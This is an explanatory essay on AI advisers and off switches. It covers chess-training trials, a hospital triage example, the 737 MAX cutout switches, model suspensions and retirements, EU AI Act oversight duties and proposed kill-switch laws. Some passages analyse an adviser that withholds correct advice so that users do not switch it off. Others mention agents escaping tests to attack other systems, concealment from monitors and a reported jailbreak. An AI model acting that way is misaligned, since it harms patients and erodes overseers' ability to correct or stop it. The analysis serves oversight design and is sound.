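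The harm came from asking for advice in positions that were difficult but within the student's reach. Asking in trivial or hopeless positions made little difference. Students who had spent more time on chess before the trial were harmed less, but stronger players were harmed no less than beginners.

The trial does not isolate the effect of user control, so it does not establish that users should not control their own help. According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the button came in addition to the automatic alerts, so students who had it could get more help and a different kind of help. No group was shown a limited number of moves set by the program. If a third group had been, and had learned as little as the students with the button, the problem would be seeing solutions rather than being free to ask for them.

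Other evidence does suggest that people are bad at choosing when to seek advice. Riedl and Bogert, in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, studied 52,000 players on an online chess platform. Players were far more likely to seek AI feedback after a success than after a failure, although feedback on failures improved their later play and feedback on successes made it worse.

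In *Taking the Easy Way Out*, Fudenberg and Levine (2026) use an economic model to show that an extra option can make a person worse off even if she never uses it. Ordinarily she could ignore the option and be no worse off, but if it is tempting, resisting it can take effort. In some cases in their model, AI leads people to acquire more skill.

A nurse who has an off switch could turn the adviser off for an hour to practise working without it. The students' behaviour in the chess trial suggests that she would seldom do so on a busy shift, even if she knew she should. If a hospital wants its nurses to practise, it will probably have to arrange the practice itself. That is no reason to remove the switch, because she may also need it to stop an adviser that has gone wrong, and the trial did not test that use.

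Knowledge at Wharton proposes remedies such as a 30-second delay or a limit on requests. These suit a learner better than a nurse at work, because a chess student who has to struggle loses only a practice game.

An adviser can also flag an important decision without recommending what to do. In a separate experiment, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues had about 300 chess players from 55 countries play some games with the best move revealed at critical moments, some with only a warning that the moment was critical, and some with no AI. Revealing the move helped most at that moment, but players then did worse on the moves that followed. Warnings gave less immediate help but also improved later moves. Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of a revealed move from the warning alone, and weaker players got less. A triage adviser could mark a patient as needing a second look without showing a triage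 level. The nurse would still have to check the unmarked patients, and people using an automated aid tend to miss problems that it fails to report.

### Withholding advice so that people keep listening

People who are given advice they don't need may start to ignore advice they do need. *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) models an adviser that plans for this. In the model, a person makes a series of decisions. Without advice, she is always right in familiar situations and right 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. The advice is always correct, but she follows it with probability θ, which represents her engagement with the adviser.

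Her engagement, θ, changes with experience. If she gets advice when she would have been right anyway, θ falls by 30%. If she would have been wrong without advice, θ rises by 30% of its distance from 1, whether or not she got advice. If she gets no advice and is right, θ stays the same.

Suppose she starts at θ = 1 and receives five pieces of advice she did not need. Her engagement falls to 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. In the next unfamiliar situation she follows the advice 17% of the time and otherwise has her usual 30% chance, so she is right with probability

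0.17 + 0.83 × 0.3 ≈ 0.42

Had the adviser given no advice until then, she would have followed it and been right.

The adviser cannot observe θ. It estimates her engagement from the only two things it can observe, how familiar the situation is and whether she was right. It then works out the likely results of advising and of not advising over the following decisions. This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

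In one simulated run of 100 decisions, the person was right 91% of the time with the planning adviser, 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. In the paper's comparison of different settings, the same starting values gave the planning adviser a smaller advantage, 86.6% to 83.6% for constant advice. Withholding advice helps in this model only if the person seldom needs it. When she was right only 80% of the time in familiar situations, the advantage vanished because the best plan was to advise every time.

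These are simulations, and the way θ rises and falls is an assumption. *Please Don't Turn Me Off* (Mayer, 2026) has since reported an experiment in which people could switch an AI's advice off and on at any time. The AI offered advice on every decision, on a random selection, or on a selection meant to complement the person's own abilities. Advice that seemed irrelevant could prompt people to switch it off, and they were slow to switch it back on even when it would clearly have helped. An unnecessary recommendation can therefore lead a person to miss many useful ones. Mayer used the results to model when people switch advice off and on, and built this model into a planner like the earlier one.

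### What the planner is trying to achieve

A planner that predicts when people will switch it off could use the prediction to help them or to stay in use, depending on what it optimises. Steyvers and Mayer's adviser scores a point when the person's decision is correct and nothing when it is wrong, so engagement matters only because a person who ignores the adviser makes more mistakes. Mayer's planner aims for complementarity, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, and it avoids being switched off as a means to that. Both models, as their makers describe them, therefore serve the person's decisions.

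If one line were changed so that the adviser scored a point for every decision at which it was still switched on, it would behave like the original with many users, since both versions would cut out irrelevant advice. But if a nurse who has become as good as the adviser switches it off, the original loses nothing and has no reason to prevent it, while the changed version loses points. Steyvers and Mayer compare their adviser to the off-switch game, but the robot in that game treats being switched off as evidence that its action was a mistake, whereas a planner rewarded for staying on would treat it only as a loss.

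The versions also differ in how they treat unwelcome advice. Suppose a nurse is about to enter level 4 for a patient whom the adviser correctly puts at level 2. Showing her the recommendation has a 50% chance of changing her mind. But she dislikes being contradicted, so it also makes her 20 percentage points more likely to turn the adviser off for the rest of her shift.

| Errors the adviser would prevent later in the shift | Expected gain now | Expected loss later | Planner scored on correct decisions | Planner scored on staying in use |
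|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Shows the recommendation | Withholds it |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Withholds it | Withholds it |

The second row is a problem even for a planner with the right goal. The planner leaves this patient in the wrong queue, without asking him, to keep the nurse's goodwill for later patients. Steyvers and Mayer's model does not include users' dislike of being contradicted, so it would not produce this result. A hospital could prevent this outcome by requiring the adviser to show any disagreement where a patient might be in danger, whatever the effect on later use.

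The hospital cannot tell from a low switch-off rate which kind of planner it has bought. Nurses may leave the adviser on because it no longer interrupts them with things they know, or because it no longer tells them when they are wrong. To find out, the hospital could have the software log every recommendation it withholds. The nurse's own level is already on record, so experts could compare the two. Withholding a recommendation that matches her level does the patient no harm. If many of the withheld recommendations differ from hers and turn out to be right, the adviser is avoiding being switched off by withholding advice that patients needed.

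## When a useful system becomes too costly to switch off

A hospital may be unable to part with an adviser that does nothing to stay in use, simply because the adviser is good. The cost of switching it off is the gap between how well the department does with the adviser and how well it does with the fallback. If nurses choose the right level for a share *A* of patients with the adviser and a share *F* without it, switching it off on a day with *n* patients adds

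*n*·(*A* − *F*)

errors. *A* rises as the developer improves the software. *F* falls if nurses lose skill, or if the hospital cuts staff because the adviser has made the work quicker. The cost can therefore grow even if nobody touches the software.

Here is an invented example for a department with 250 patients a day:

| Year | Right with the adviser | Right with the fallback | Gap | Extra errors per day off |
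|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 80% | 4 points | 10 |
| 2 | 87% | 79% | 8 points | 20 |
| 3 | 89% | 77% | 12 points | 30 |
| 4 | 91% | 75% | 16 points | 40 |
| 5 | 92% | 72% | 20 points | 50 |

By the fifth year, a day without the adviser adds five times as many errors as it did in the first. The adviser has gained eight points and the fallback has lost eight, so each accounts for half of the growth in the gap between them.

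Now suppose the hospital hears that a software update may have a fault, and that a faulty adviser would be right about only 60% of patients. If *p* is the chance of a fault, leaving the adviser on gives an expected accuracy of (1 − *p*)*·A* + 0.6*p*, and switching it off gives *F*. Switching off is the better choice only if

*p* > (*A* − *F*) / (*A* − 0.6)

In the first year, a 17% chance of a fault is enough to justify switching the system off, but by the fifth year the chance must be 63%. The off switch works throughout, though the hospital has less and less reason to use it.

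A manager who leaves the adviser on in the fifth year, despite a 50% chance of a fault, may be doing the best thing for that day's patients. The hospital made its mistake earlier, by letting its fallback decline.

Switching off an adviser can slow people down as well as make them less accurate. Suppose 12 patients arrive each hour, and the nurses can triage 14 an hour with the adviser but only 10 without it. With the adviser off, the queue grows by two patients an hour, so after six hours 12 people are waiting to be triaged. An outage that a department can easily manage for an hour may become dangerous after several.

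The gap also affects the hospital's dealings with its vendor. In the first year, the hospital can credibly threaten to cancel the contract if the vendor is slow to fix a fault. By the fifth year, both sides know that cancelling would hurt patients, so the vendor can fix faults more slowly or charge more.

### What a stop has to leave behind

Engineers who design industrial machinery have long had to decide what should happen after somebody presses stop. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop:

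| Category | What happens on a machine | A rough equivalent for the triage adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The moving parts lose power immediately | The panel goes blank at once |
| 1 | The machine brakes under power, then loses power once it has stopped | The software lists the patients it has recently assessed, then shuts down |
| 2 | The machine brakes under power and stays powered | Recommendations stop, but the screen still shows vital signs and flags missing ones |

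Cutting the power immediately can be dangerous. A saw blade may go on spinning when a brake could have stopped it in seconds, and a crane that lifts scrap with an electromagnet drops its load. A controlled stop avoids these problems, but it depends on the machine's controls, which may be the part that has failed. For an emergency stop, the standard allows only categories 0 and 1, both of which end with power removed from the moving parts.

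A good stop ends in a safe state, meaning one where things don't get worse while nobody is in control. A blank panel is safe enough for the next patient, whom a nurse will assess herself, but it doesn't help people already in the queue. If the adviser has underrated chest pain since an update at 8 a.m. and the hospital switches it off at noon, some of that morning's patients are still in the waiting room with the wrong level. With the list in the category 1 stop, the nurses would know whom to reassess.

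People also need time to take over. If it takes 40 minutes to call in another nurse, a hospital that is switching off an adviser as a precaution should call her first.

The third requirement is easy to overlook. People may need some of a system's functions in order to manage without the rest. If nurses record blood pressure in the same program that recommends the triage level, shutting it down means they lose the form as well as the advice. With software agents, the stop itself may be incomplete. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that stop commands in six common agent frameworks do not always prevent further actions.

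### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 10 March 2019, the pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 switched off an automatic system that was forcing the nose of their Boeing 737 MAX down. About three minutes later the aeroplane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

The system, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), autonomously moved the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor showed the aeroplane meeting the air at too steep an angle. Setting the stabiliser so that the aeroplane holds its attitude is called trimming. Pilots usually trim with electric switches on the control yoke, but they can also turn a wheel by hand.

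The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) explains how pilots could interrupt MCAS. Their electric trim switches overrode it immediately, but if the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS would start again five seconds after they stopped trimming. Pulling back on the control column normally interrupts nose-down trim on a 737, but Boeing had changed this for MCAS, which had to work while a pilot was pulling back. The remaining way to stop MCAS was to use the two cutout switches beside the pilots. Moving either one to "cutout" removed power from the motor that drove the stabiliser, so neither MCAS nor the pilots' electric switches could move it.

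The timeline comes from the Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019). A lower stabiliser setting pushes the nose further down.

| Time (UTC) | What happened | Stabiliser setting |
|---|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | The left sensor went wrong just after take-off, soon showing 74.5° while the right one showed about 15° | |
| 05:40:00 | Automatic trim pushed the nose down for nine seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 |
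| 05:40:12 | The pilots trimmed up electrically | Up to 2.4 |
| 05:40:20 | Automatic trim pushed the nose down again | Down to 0.4 |
| 05:40:28 | The pilots trimmed up again | Up to 2.3 |
| 05:40:35 | The first officer called for the cutout switches, and the captain agreed | 2.3 |
| 05:40:41 | A third automatic command had no effect | 2.3 |
| 05:41:54 | The first officer tried to trim by hand and reported that it was not working | Drifting down to 2.1 |
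| 05:43:11 | The pilots made two brief electric inputs | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| 05:43:20 | Automatic trim pushed the nose down once more | 2.3 to 1.0 |

The failed command at 05:40:41 shows that the cutout switches worked. But they stopped the stabiliser at about half its earlier setting, and both pilots had to pull on their columns to hold the nose up. The aeroplane was also getting faster, and The Air Current reports that the trim wheel becomes harder to turn as speed and airflow over the stabiliser increase.

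In *Ethiopian interim report on Max 737*, Magnis, a member of a pilots' forum, quotes the investigators' test of the manual trim wheel. Nobody could turn it with one hand, and turning it with two took 30 to 40 pounds of force. The rig could only reproduce a stabiliser 1.5 units out of place, but on the flight it was 2.5 units out, so the real wheel was probably even harder to turn.

Electric trim moved the stabiliser again at 05:43:11, so somebody must have restored power to the motor, most likely because the pilots needed electric trim and had no other way to get it. Restoring power also restored MCAS, which began the final dive nine seconds later. The pilots had correctly identified the faulty system and turned it off, but that had also turned off the electric trim, which they couldn't manage without.

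A few months earlier, in October 2018, a Lion Air crew had used the same switches in similar circumstances and landed safely, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The crew of Lion Air flight 610 did not use them the next day, and all 189 people on board died, a toll recorded in ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*.

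A cutout could therefore be enough if the stabiliser was in a reasonable position when the power went off. The Ethiopian crew might have held their electric trim switches until the aeroplane was back in trim and only then cut the power, which would have been a controlled stop in the machinery standard's sense. Boeing assumed crews would trim fully back to neutral when it designed the five-second reset. But this crew had to work out the right order in less than a minute, while one control column shook with a false stall warning.

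On earlier 737s, one cutout switch disabled the pilots' electric trim switches and the other disabled automatic control, according to the Wikipedia article *Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System*. With that arrangement, the crew might have stopped MCAS and kept their electric trim. The drawback of separate switches is that a pilot in a hurry can choose the wrong one.

Investigators disagreed about how much blame the crew deserved. The Ethiopian investigators found that the most probable cause was repeated MCAS commands based on a false sensor reading, according to the findings reproduced in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. They also faulted Boeing for relying on a single sensor and assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and deal with it. French and American investigators harshly criticised the report, according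 to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). The throttles stayed near take-off power for most of the flight, and the trim wheel would have been easier to turn at a lower speed. It is fair to criticise the crew for this, but a fallback is poor if it works only when frightened people also remember to slow down.

Aviation authorities then grounded the whole MAX fleet. This was much easier to do safely, because a parked aeroplane is safe and airlines could use other aircraft or cancel flights. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* lists the conditions for returning the fleet to service, which included design changes to help crews recognise and respond to erroneous stabiliser movement, and a sensor test and a readiness flight for each aeroplane.

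### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released a new model in two versions on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that day.

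As with the cutout switches, the only available control affected much more than it needed to. The government wanted to exclude some users, but Anthropic could do that only by excluding all of them.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the researchers' prompts got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion. The company also says that government researchers who tested the safeguards agreed that the protections were extraordinarily strong.

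The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Firms that used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. In *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, McCann (2026) warned businesses not to expect a simple return to normal.

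Users lost their newest model without notice, but they had good fallbacks because Anthropic's other models and its competitors' kept running. Few people could have rebuilt their work around Fable 5 in three days. In what they published at the time, users and journalists expressed more surprise than injury. The software developer Simon Willison called the news "nuts" in *13th June 2026*, and Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order* described the technology world as "scrambling". The order would probably have done far more damage after two years of use, because by then many firms would have built their work around the model and stopped maintaining alternatives.

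### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. The removal was a product decision that no authority had ordered, and OpenAI reversed it for paying subscribers after users objected. According to OpenAI (2026), some users said they needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

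On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It said that newer models now offered more warmth and more control over style, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that it wanted to concentrate on the models most people used. The 0.1% may understate demand for the model. If the figure is a share of all users, the total includes many who did not pay and so could not choose GPT-4o. Even 0.1% of 100 million people would be 100,000.

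The replacements were not permanent either. OpenAI said it had improved GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in response to users' feedback, but its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* shows that it retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than a month after GPT-4o.

The two withdrawals of GPT-4o show that users can feel a loss that a performance test would miss. GPT-5 may have been better at most tasks, but users had grown used to GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some people had become attached to GPT-4o, which it describes as people-pleasing. Their distress was real, but that doesn't mean a flattering model was good for them. A hospital could face something similar if nurses protested at losing an adviser that mostly agreed with them.

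OpenAI could restore GPT-4o in August 2025 without reversing a safety decision, because it had withdrawn the model to simplify its product. If it had withdrawn the model over a dangerous fault, the same protests and risk of losing subscribers would have pushed it towards restoring an unsafe system.

### Keeping a stop affordable

A hospital can narrow the gap by keeping its fallback in good condition, but it has to test the fallback to know whether it has succeeded. A planned unaided shift can serve as the test if the hospital also measures how long the nurses take to catch up with arrivals and checks that the staff on duty know who may order a stop. In a 12-hour shift with 125 patients, the test would cause about five extra errors in the first year of the earlier example and 25 in the fifth, so delaying it makes it more dangerous. Testing for an hour on a quiet night would be safer, but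 it would make the fallback look better than it is.

ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, which found that 79% of organisations lacked a tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks, a data security software company, may benefit from such worries, but it had forecast only 60%. In the same article, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security advises firms to list the AI models in their critical processes, along with the suppliers, data and systems connected to them. Without such a list, a firm may not learn what depends on a model until the model stops.

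The hospital could also narrow the gap by having a second supplier ready. If a rival adviser were right about 88% of the hospital's patients, switching off the main adviser in the fifth year would reduce accuracy by four percentage points instead of 20, and a 12.5% chance of a fault would justify doing so, instead of 63%. The hospital would have to pay for two products, connect both to its records and train nurses on each. The nurses would still be out of practice, and both advisers could be lost at once to a power cut or, if they were built on the same underlying model, to an order against that model. Guccione notes that smaller firms are more likely to depend on the same few frontier models.

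Gradual withdrawal gives people time to adapt. OpenAI lets business and education customers turn on some older models for a limited period, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Everyone who depends on a model needs to know the dates, including people who get it through another company. In *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*, posted on a Microsoft forum the day after GPT-4o left ChatGPT, Patel (2026) asked whether a March retirement date also applied to Azure Foundry. He asked because he needed to switch models before his live system failed.

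A hospital may have to withdraw an adviser gradually even after confirming a fault. Suppose an update cuts the adviser's accuracy to 76%. In the first year, nurses working without it would judge 80% of patients correctly, so the hospital should switch it off at once. In the fifth year, they would judge only 72% correctly, and patients would do better if the hospital left the adviser on, warned the nurses about the fault and gave them practice until they could beat 76% alone. In the meantime, patients would be relying on a system the hospital knew was defective. That would be hard to accept if the fault occasionally caused a disastrous error, even if average accuracy was still higher with the adviser on.

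The hospital could also limit what it delegates. It could keep enough nurses to do triage without the adviser, though it would give up much of the saving that made the adviser attractive. It could also avoid connecting other tasks to the adviser. If the recommended triage level automatically triggers blood tests and a bed reservation, switching the adviser off stops those too. Separate switches would help, as they might have on the 737 MAX, but somebody has to build and maintain them, and staff have to know which to use.

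### The harm of withholding a good system

All these precautions use money and staff time that could have gone to patients, but not buying the adviser, the most cautious choice, would also hurt people. Suppose the nurses in the example would have kept assessing 80% of patients correctly if the hospital had never bought the adviser. Over five years, the adviser would then prevent about 39,000 errors, and a week's outage in the fifth year would reduce that number by about 350. Fear of dependence, like fear of skill loss, is therefore a weak reason to refuse a good adviser.

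Anthropic made a similar objection to the Fable 5 order. It argued that one narrow way around the safeguards did not justify recalling a model that, by its account, had reached hundreds of millions of people. It also argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. However, it accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process. Gary Barlet of Illumio, a security company, warns in the ITPro article that a shutdown imposed too readily could cause disruption and economic harm.

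If weaker models could do everything that worried the government, as Anthropic claimed, suspending Fable 5 prevented little misuse. But users lost whatever it did better in all other kinds of work, so they could lose a lot even when a recall achieved almost nothing. A recall would prevent more misuse if the fault exposed an ability that no other model had.

People harmed by switching an adviser off are hard to identify. A patient who waits too long because the adviser was off won't know that it would have put her first, but if a faulty adviser sends a patient to the wrong queue, she may have a recommendation on file to show a lawyer. A manager worried about blame could therefore switch the adviser off too readily, while one worried about long queues and staff complaints could leave it on too long.

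The estimate of 39,000 errors leaves out rare disasters. MCAS was meant to make an aeroplane safer to handle, but it contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. A triage adviser can do less harm in a day, even at worst, so the case for using a good one is strong. The tests are still worth running, because two 12-hour tests a year would add about 150 errors over the same five years, less than half of one percent of the errors the adviser prevents.

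## What laws and proposed laws require

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) has some of the most detailed rules on human oversight of AI. It requires that certain people be able to overrule an AI adviser and switch it off, but it does not expressly require a hospital to test how it would manage without one. Several American politicians proposed laws in 2026 that would require AI companies to be able to shut down dangerous systems. Some versions would also let a government order a shutdown, which would remove a system's good advice along with the bad. Such an order is meant for emergencies that no single user could stop, whereas a nurse's override protects the patient she is treating.

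### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems, and its list of these includes triage systems for emergency patients. Under Article 14, the provider (roughly, the developer) must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

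- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The provider must build the necessary measures into the system where technically feasible, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it.

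These powers belong to whoever the deployer puts in charge of oversight, who may not be the person using the system. A hospital could name a supervisor on another floor as the overseer and give the front-desk nurse who uses the system no override. The hospital would then have to explain how someone who never sees the patients can oversee the system effectively. An adviser that only its vendor can switch off would be harder to defend, because the overseer could not interrupt it.

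When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Separate confirmation matters because a second checker adds little if each person assumes the other has looked.

The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator. This could create a dilemma for the hospital whose faulty adviser was still right about 76% of patients, because its nurses alone would have been right about only 72%, and suspending the adviser would hurt patients. The Act borrows its definition of risk from product-safety law, under which the danger must go beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended purpose.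 The hospital could argue that an adviser that still does better than the nurses alone does not meet that definition, but it could be found in breach for continuing to use a system it knew was defective.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that year moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include triage. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as lifts, the date is 2 August 2028. A triage tool that counts as a medical device may come under the later date. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must eventually comply anyway.

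### The person the decision is about

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which is already in force, gives people such as patients and loan applicants a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

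In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a company to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the software produces. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated people's credit scores, and banks decided whether to lend. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a triage level that nurses always accept might count as an automated decision. But that case concerned credit, and a court might take a different view of a nurse who has looked at the patient.

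### Proposals for emergency shutdown

European authorities can already take AI systems off the market. If a high-risk system presents a risk and breaks the AI Act's rules, the national regulator must tell the company to fix, withdraw or recall it by a deadline of at most 15 working days. That is quick for a product recall but very slow for software agents breaking into other companies' computers. The American proposals are meant for that kind of emergency.

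The most detailed of these laws and proposals is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. The version posted by its sponsor, Ted Lieu, covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A Reed Smith lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* expects few companies to reach that threshold. The maker of a triage tool almost certainly would not reach it, but the company behind the large model that the tool runs on might.

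These companies would have to be able to stop the system from producing output, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down entirely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that one of four things had happened:

- somebody or something had sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut down;
- the system had behaved in an unintended way that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage;
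- the system had concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system had pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The last of these would give the Secretary a lot of discretion, because almost any serious misbehaviour could be described as pursuing an unintended goal. The requirement that the order be proportionate to the incident limits this discretion somewhat.

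The bill also excludes anything that happens during "structured testing". Companies need to be able to provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory without triggering a shutdown. But many of the incidents behind these proposals, including the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, began when agents escaped from a test, so a company could claim that such an attack was part of the test. The better reading is surely that a test ends once the agents reach somebody else's computers, and the bill would be stronger if it made this explicit.

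A company that received an order would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to reply. If the Secretary did not reply, the request would fail. The order would stay in force during this time, so a mistaken one could last a week before the deadline for a reply. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, which is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year from its system, but about 15% of the daily revenue of one that earns $50 billion.

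Unlike Article 14, the bill directly addresses effects on users. When the department writes its rules, it must consider requiring graduated measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability, or moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. It must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. After an order, the company must tell users, as far as practicable, how the order may affect them. The notice would help a hospital, but it would come too late for nurses to practise working without the system.

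Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States and leave companies in control of it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul objected, asking, "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" Paul proposed a committee to study the risks instead, which Kennedy rejected as a delay.

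In Europe the answer to Paul's question will often be yes, but the mandate isn't much of a burden for an AI adviser, because a button that clears a drug recommendation from the screen is cheap to build. His worry makes more sense if the mandate is vague, because a small software company would not know whether its product counted as advanced or what its switch had to stop.

Two days later, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an executive order on the subject. It gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to state law, but did not require anyone to install a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). One idea in the order was to have an independent organisation continually verify that the switch works, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill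 Switch”* (2026). In 2024 Newsom had vetoed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully.

The resulting report recommends that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays the Anadolu Agency, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the power as meant for cases where a company refuses to contain its own system.

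| Proposal | Systems covered | Who could order a stop | Trigger | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop, from companies earning at least $500 million from them | The Secretary of Homeland Security | One of four kinds of incident has happened | Ted Lieu introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July; still a proposal |
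| AI Emergency Button Act | Advanced models sold in the United States | The company | Left to the company; Kennedy's concern is a system that people can no longer control | One senator blocked fast passage on 16 September |
| California's recommendations | Advanced models from major developers | State officials | An imminent catastrophic threat or serious risk of losing control | Not binding; the legislature would have to pass a law |

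California's legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

The federal bill and the California report differ most in when officials could act. Under the federal bill, the Secretary has to wait for an incident, though concealment or interference with a shutdown would count as one even if nobody had been hurt. California's officials could act on a threat that had not yet done any harm. That could prevent a disaster, but it also makes mistakes more likely, because officials would be judging a forecast. The chance to go to court and the duty to use the least restrictive measure therefore matter more under California's approach.

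The other big disagreement is over who should hold the switch. A company knows its own system best and can act within minutes, but it loses money and reputation by stopping it. A government can act when a company won't, but it may know very little about who depends on the system, and an official could use the power to punish a company the government dislikes. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June showed that the federal government can already force a model offline using other powers, with little notice and no published test for when it may do so. A law with defined triggers and a right of appeal could therefore restrain officials as well as empower them, provided they could no longer get around it by using the older powers.

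### Where a stop can happen

Most of these proposals treat the kill switch as something the developer has. Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), point out that people can interrupt an AI system at many technical levels, from the chips to the software and the network. The company that controls a given level may not be the developer. Each level also allows narrow and broad interventions. The first row here comes from the AI Kill Switch Act, and the others from CSET's examples:

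| Level | Narrow stop | Broad stop |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Suspend one account | End access for all users |
| Network | Block one internet address temporarily | Cut connections between many addresses |
| Physical infrastructure | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a whole data centre |

The right level at which to intervene depends on the incident. If a criminal is using a commercial model to attack a bank, the developer can close his account without affecting other users. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge is harder to stop, and CSET suggests that doing so may take several broad measures and much more coordination. If the agent has copied itself onto rented computers in another country, the developer's switch would not reach the copy, and only the owner of those computers or the network operator could stop it.

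The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary give orders only to companies that meet its definition, which probably excludes businesses that only rent out computers. A developer also could not recall a model that people have already downloaded to their own machines. The bill would require the department to consider how developers release their models when it updates the definitions, but new definitions would not give developers control of downloaded copies.

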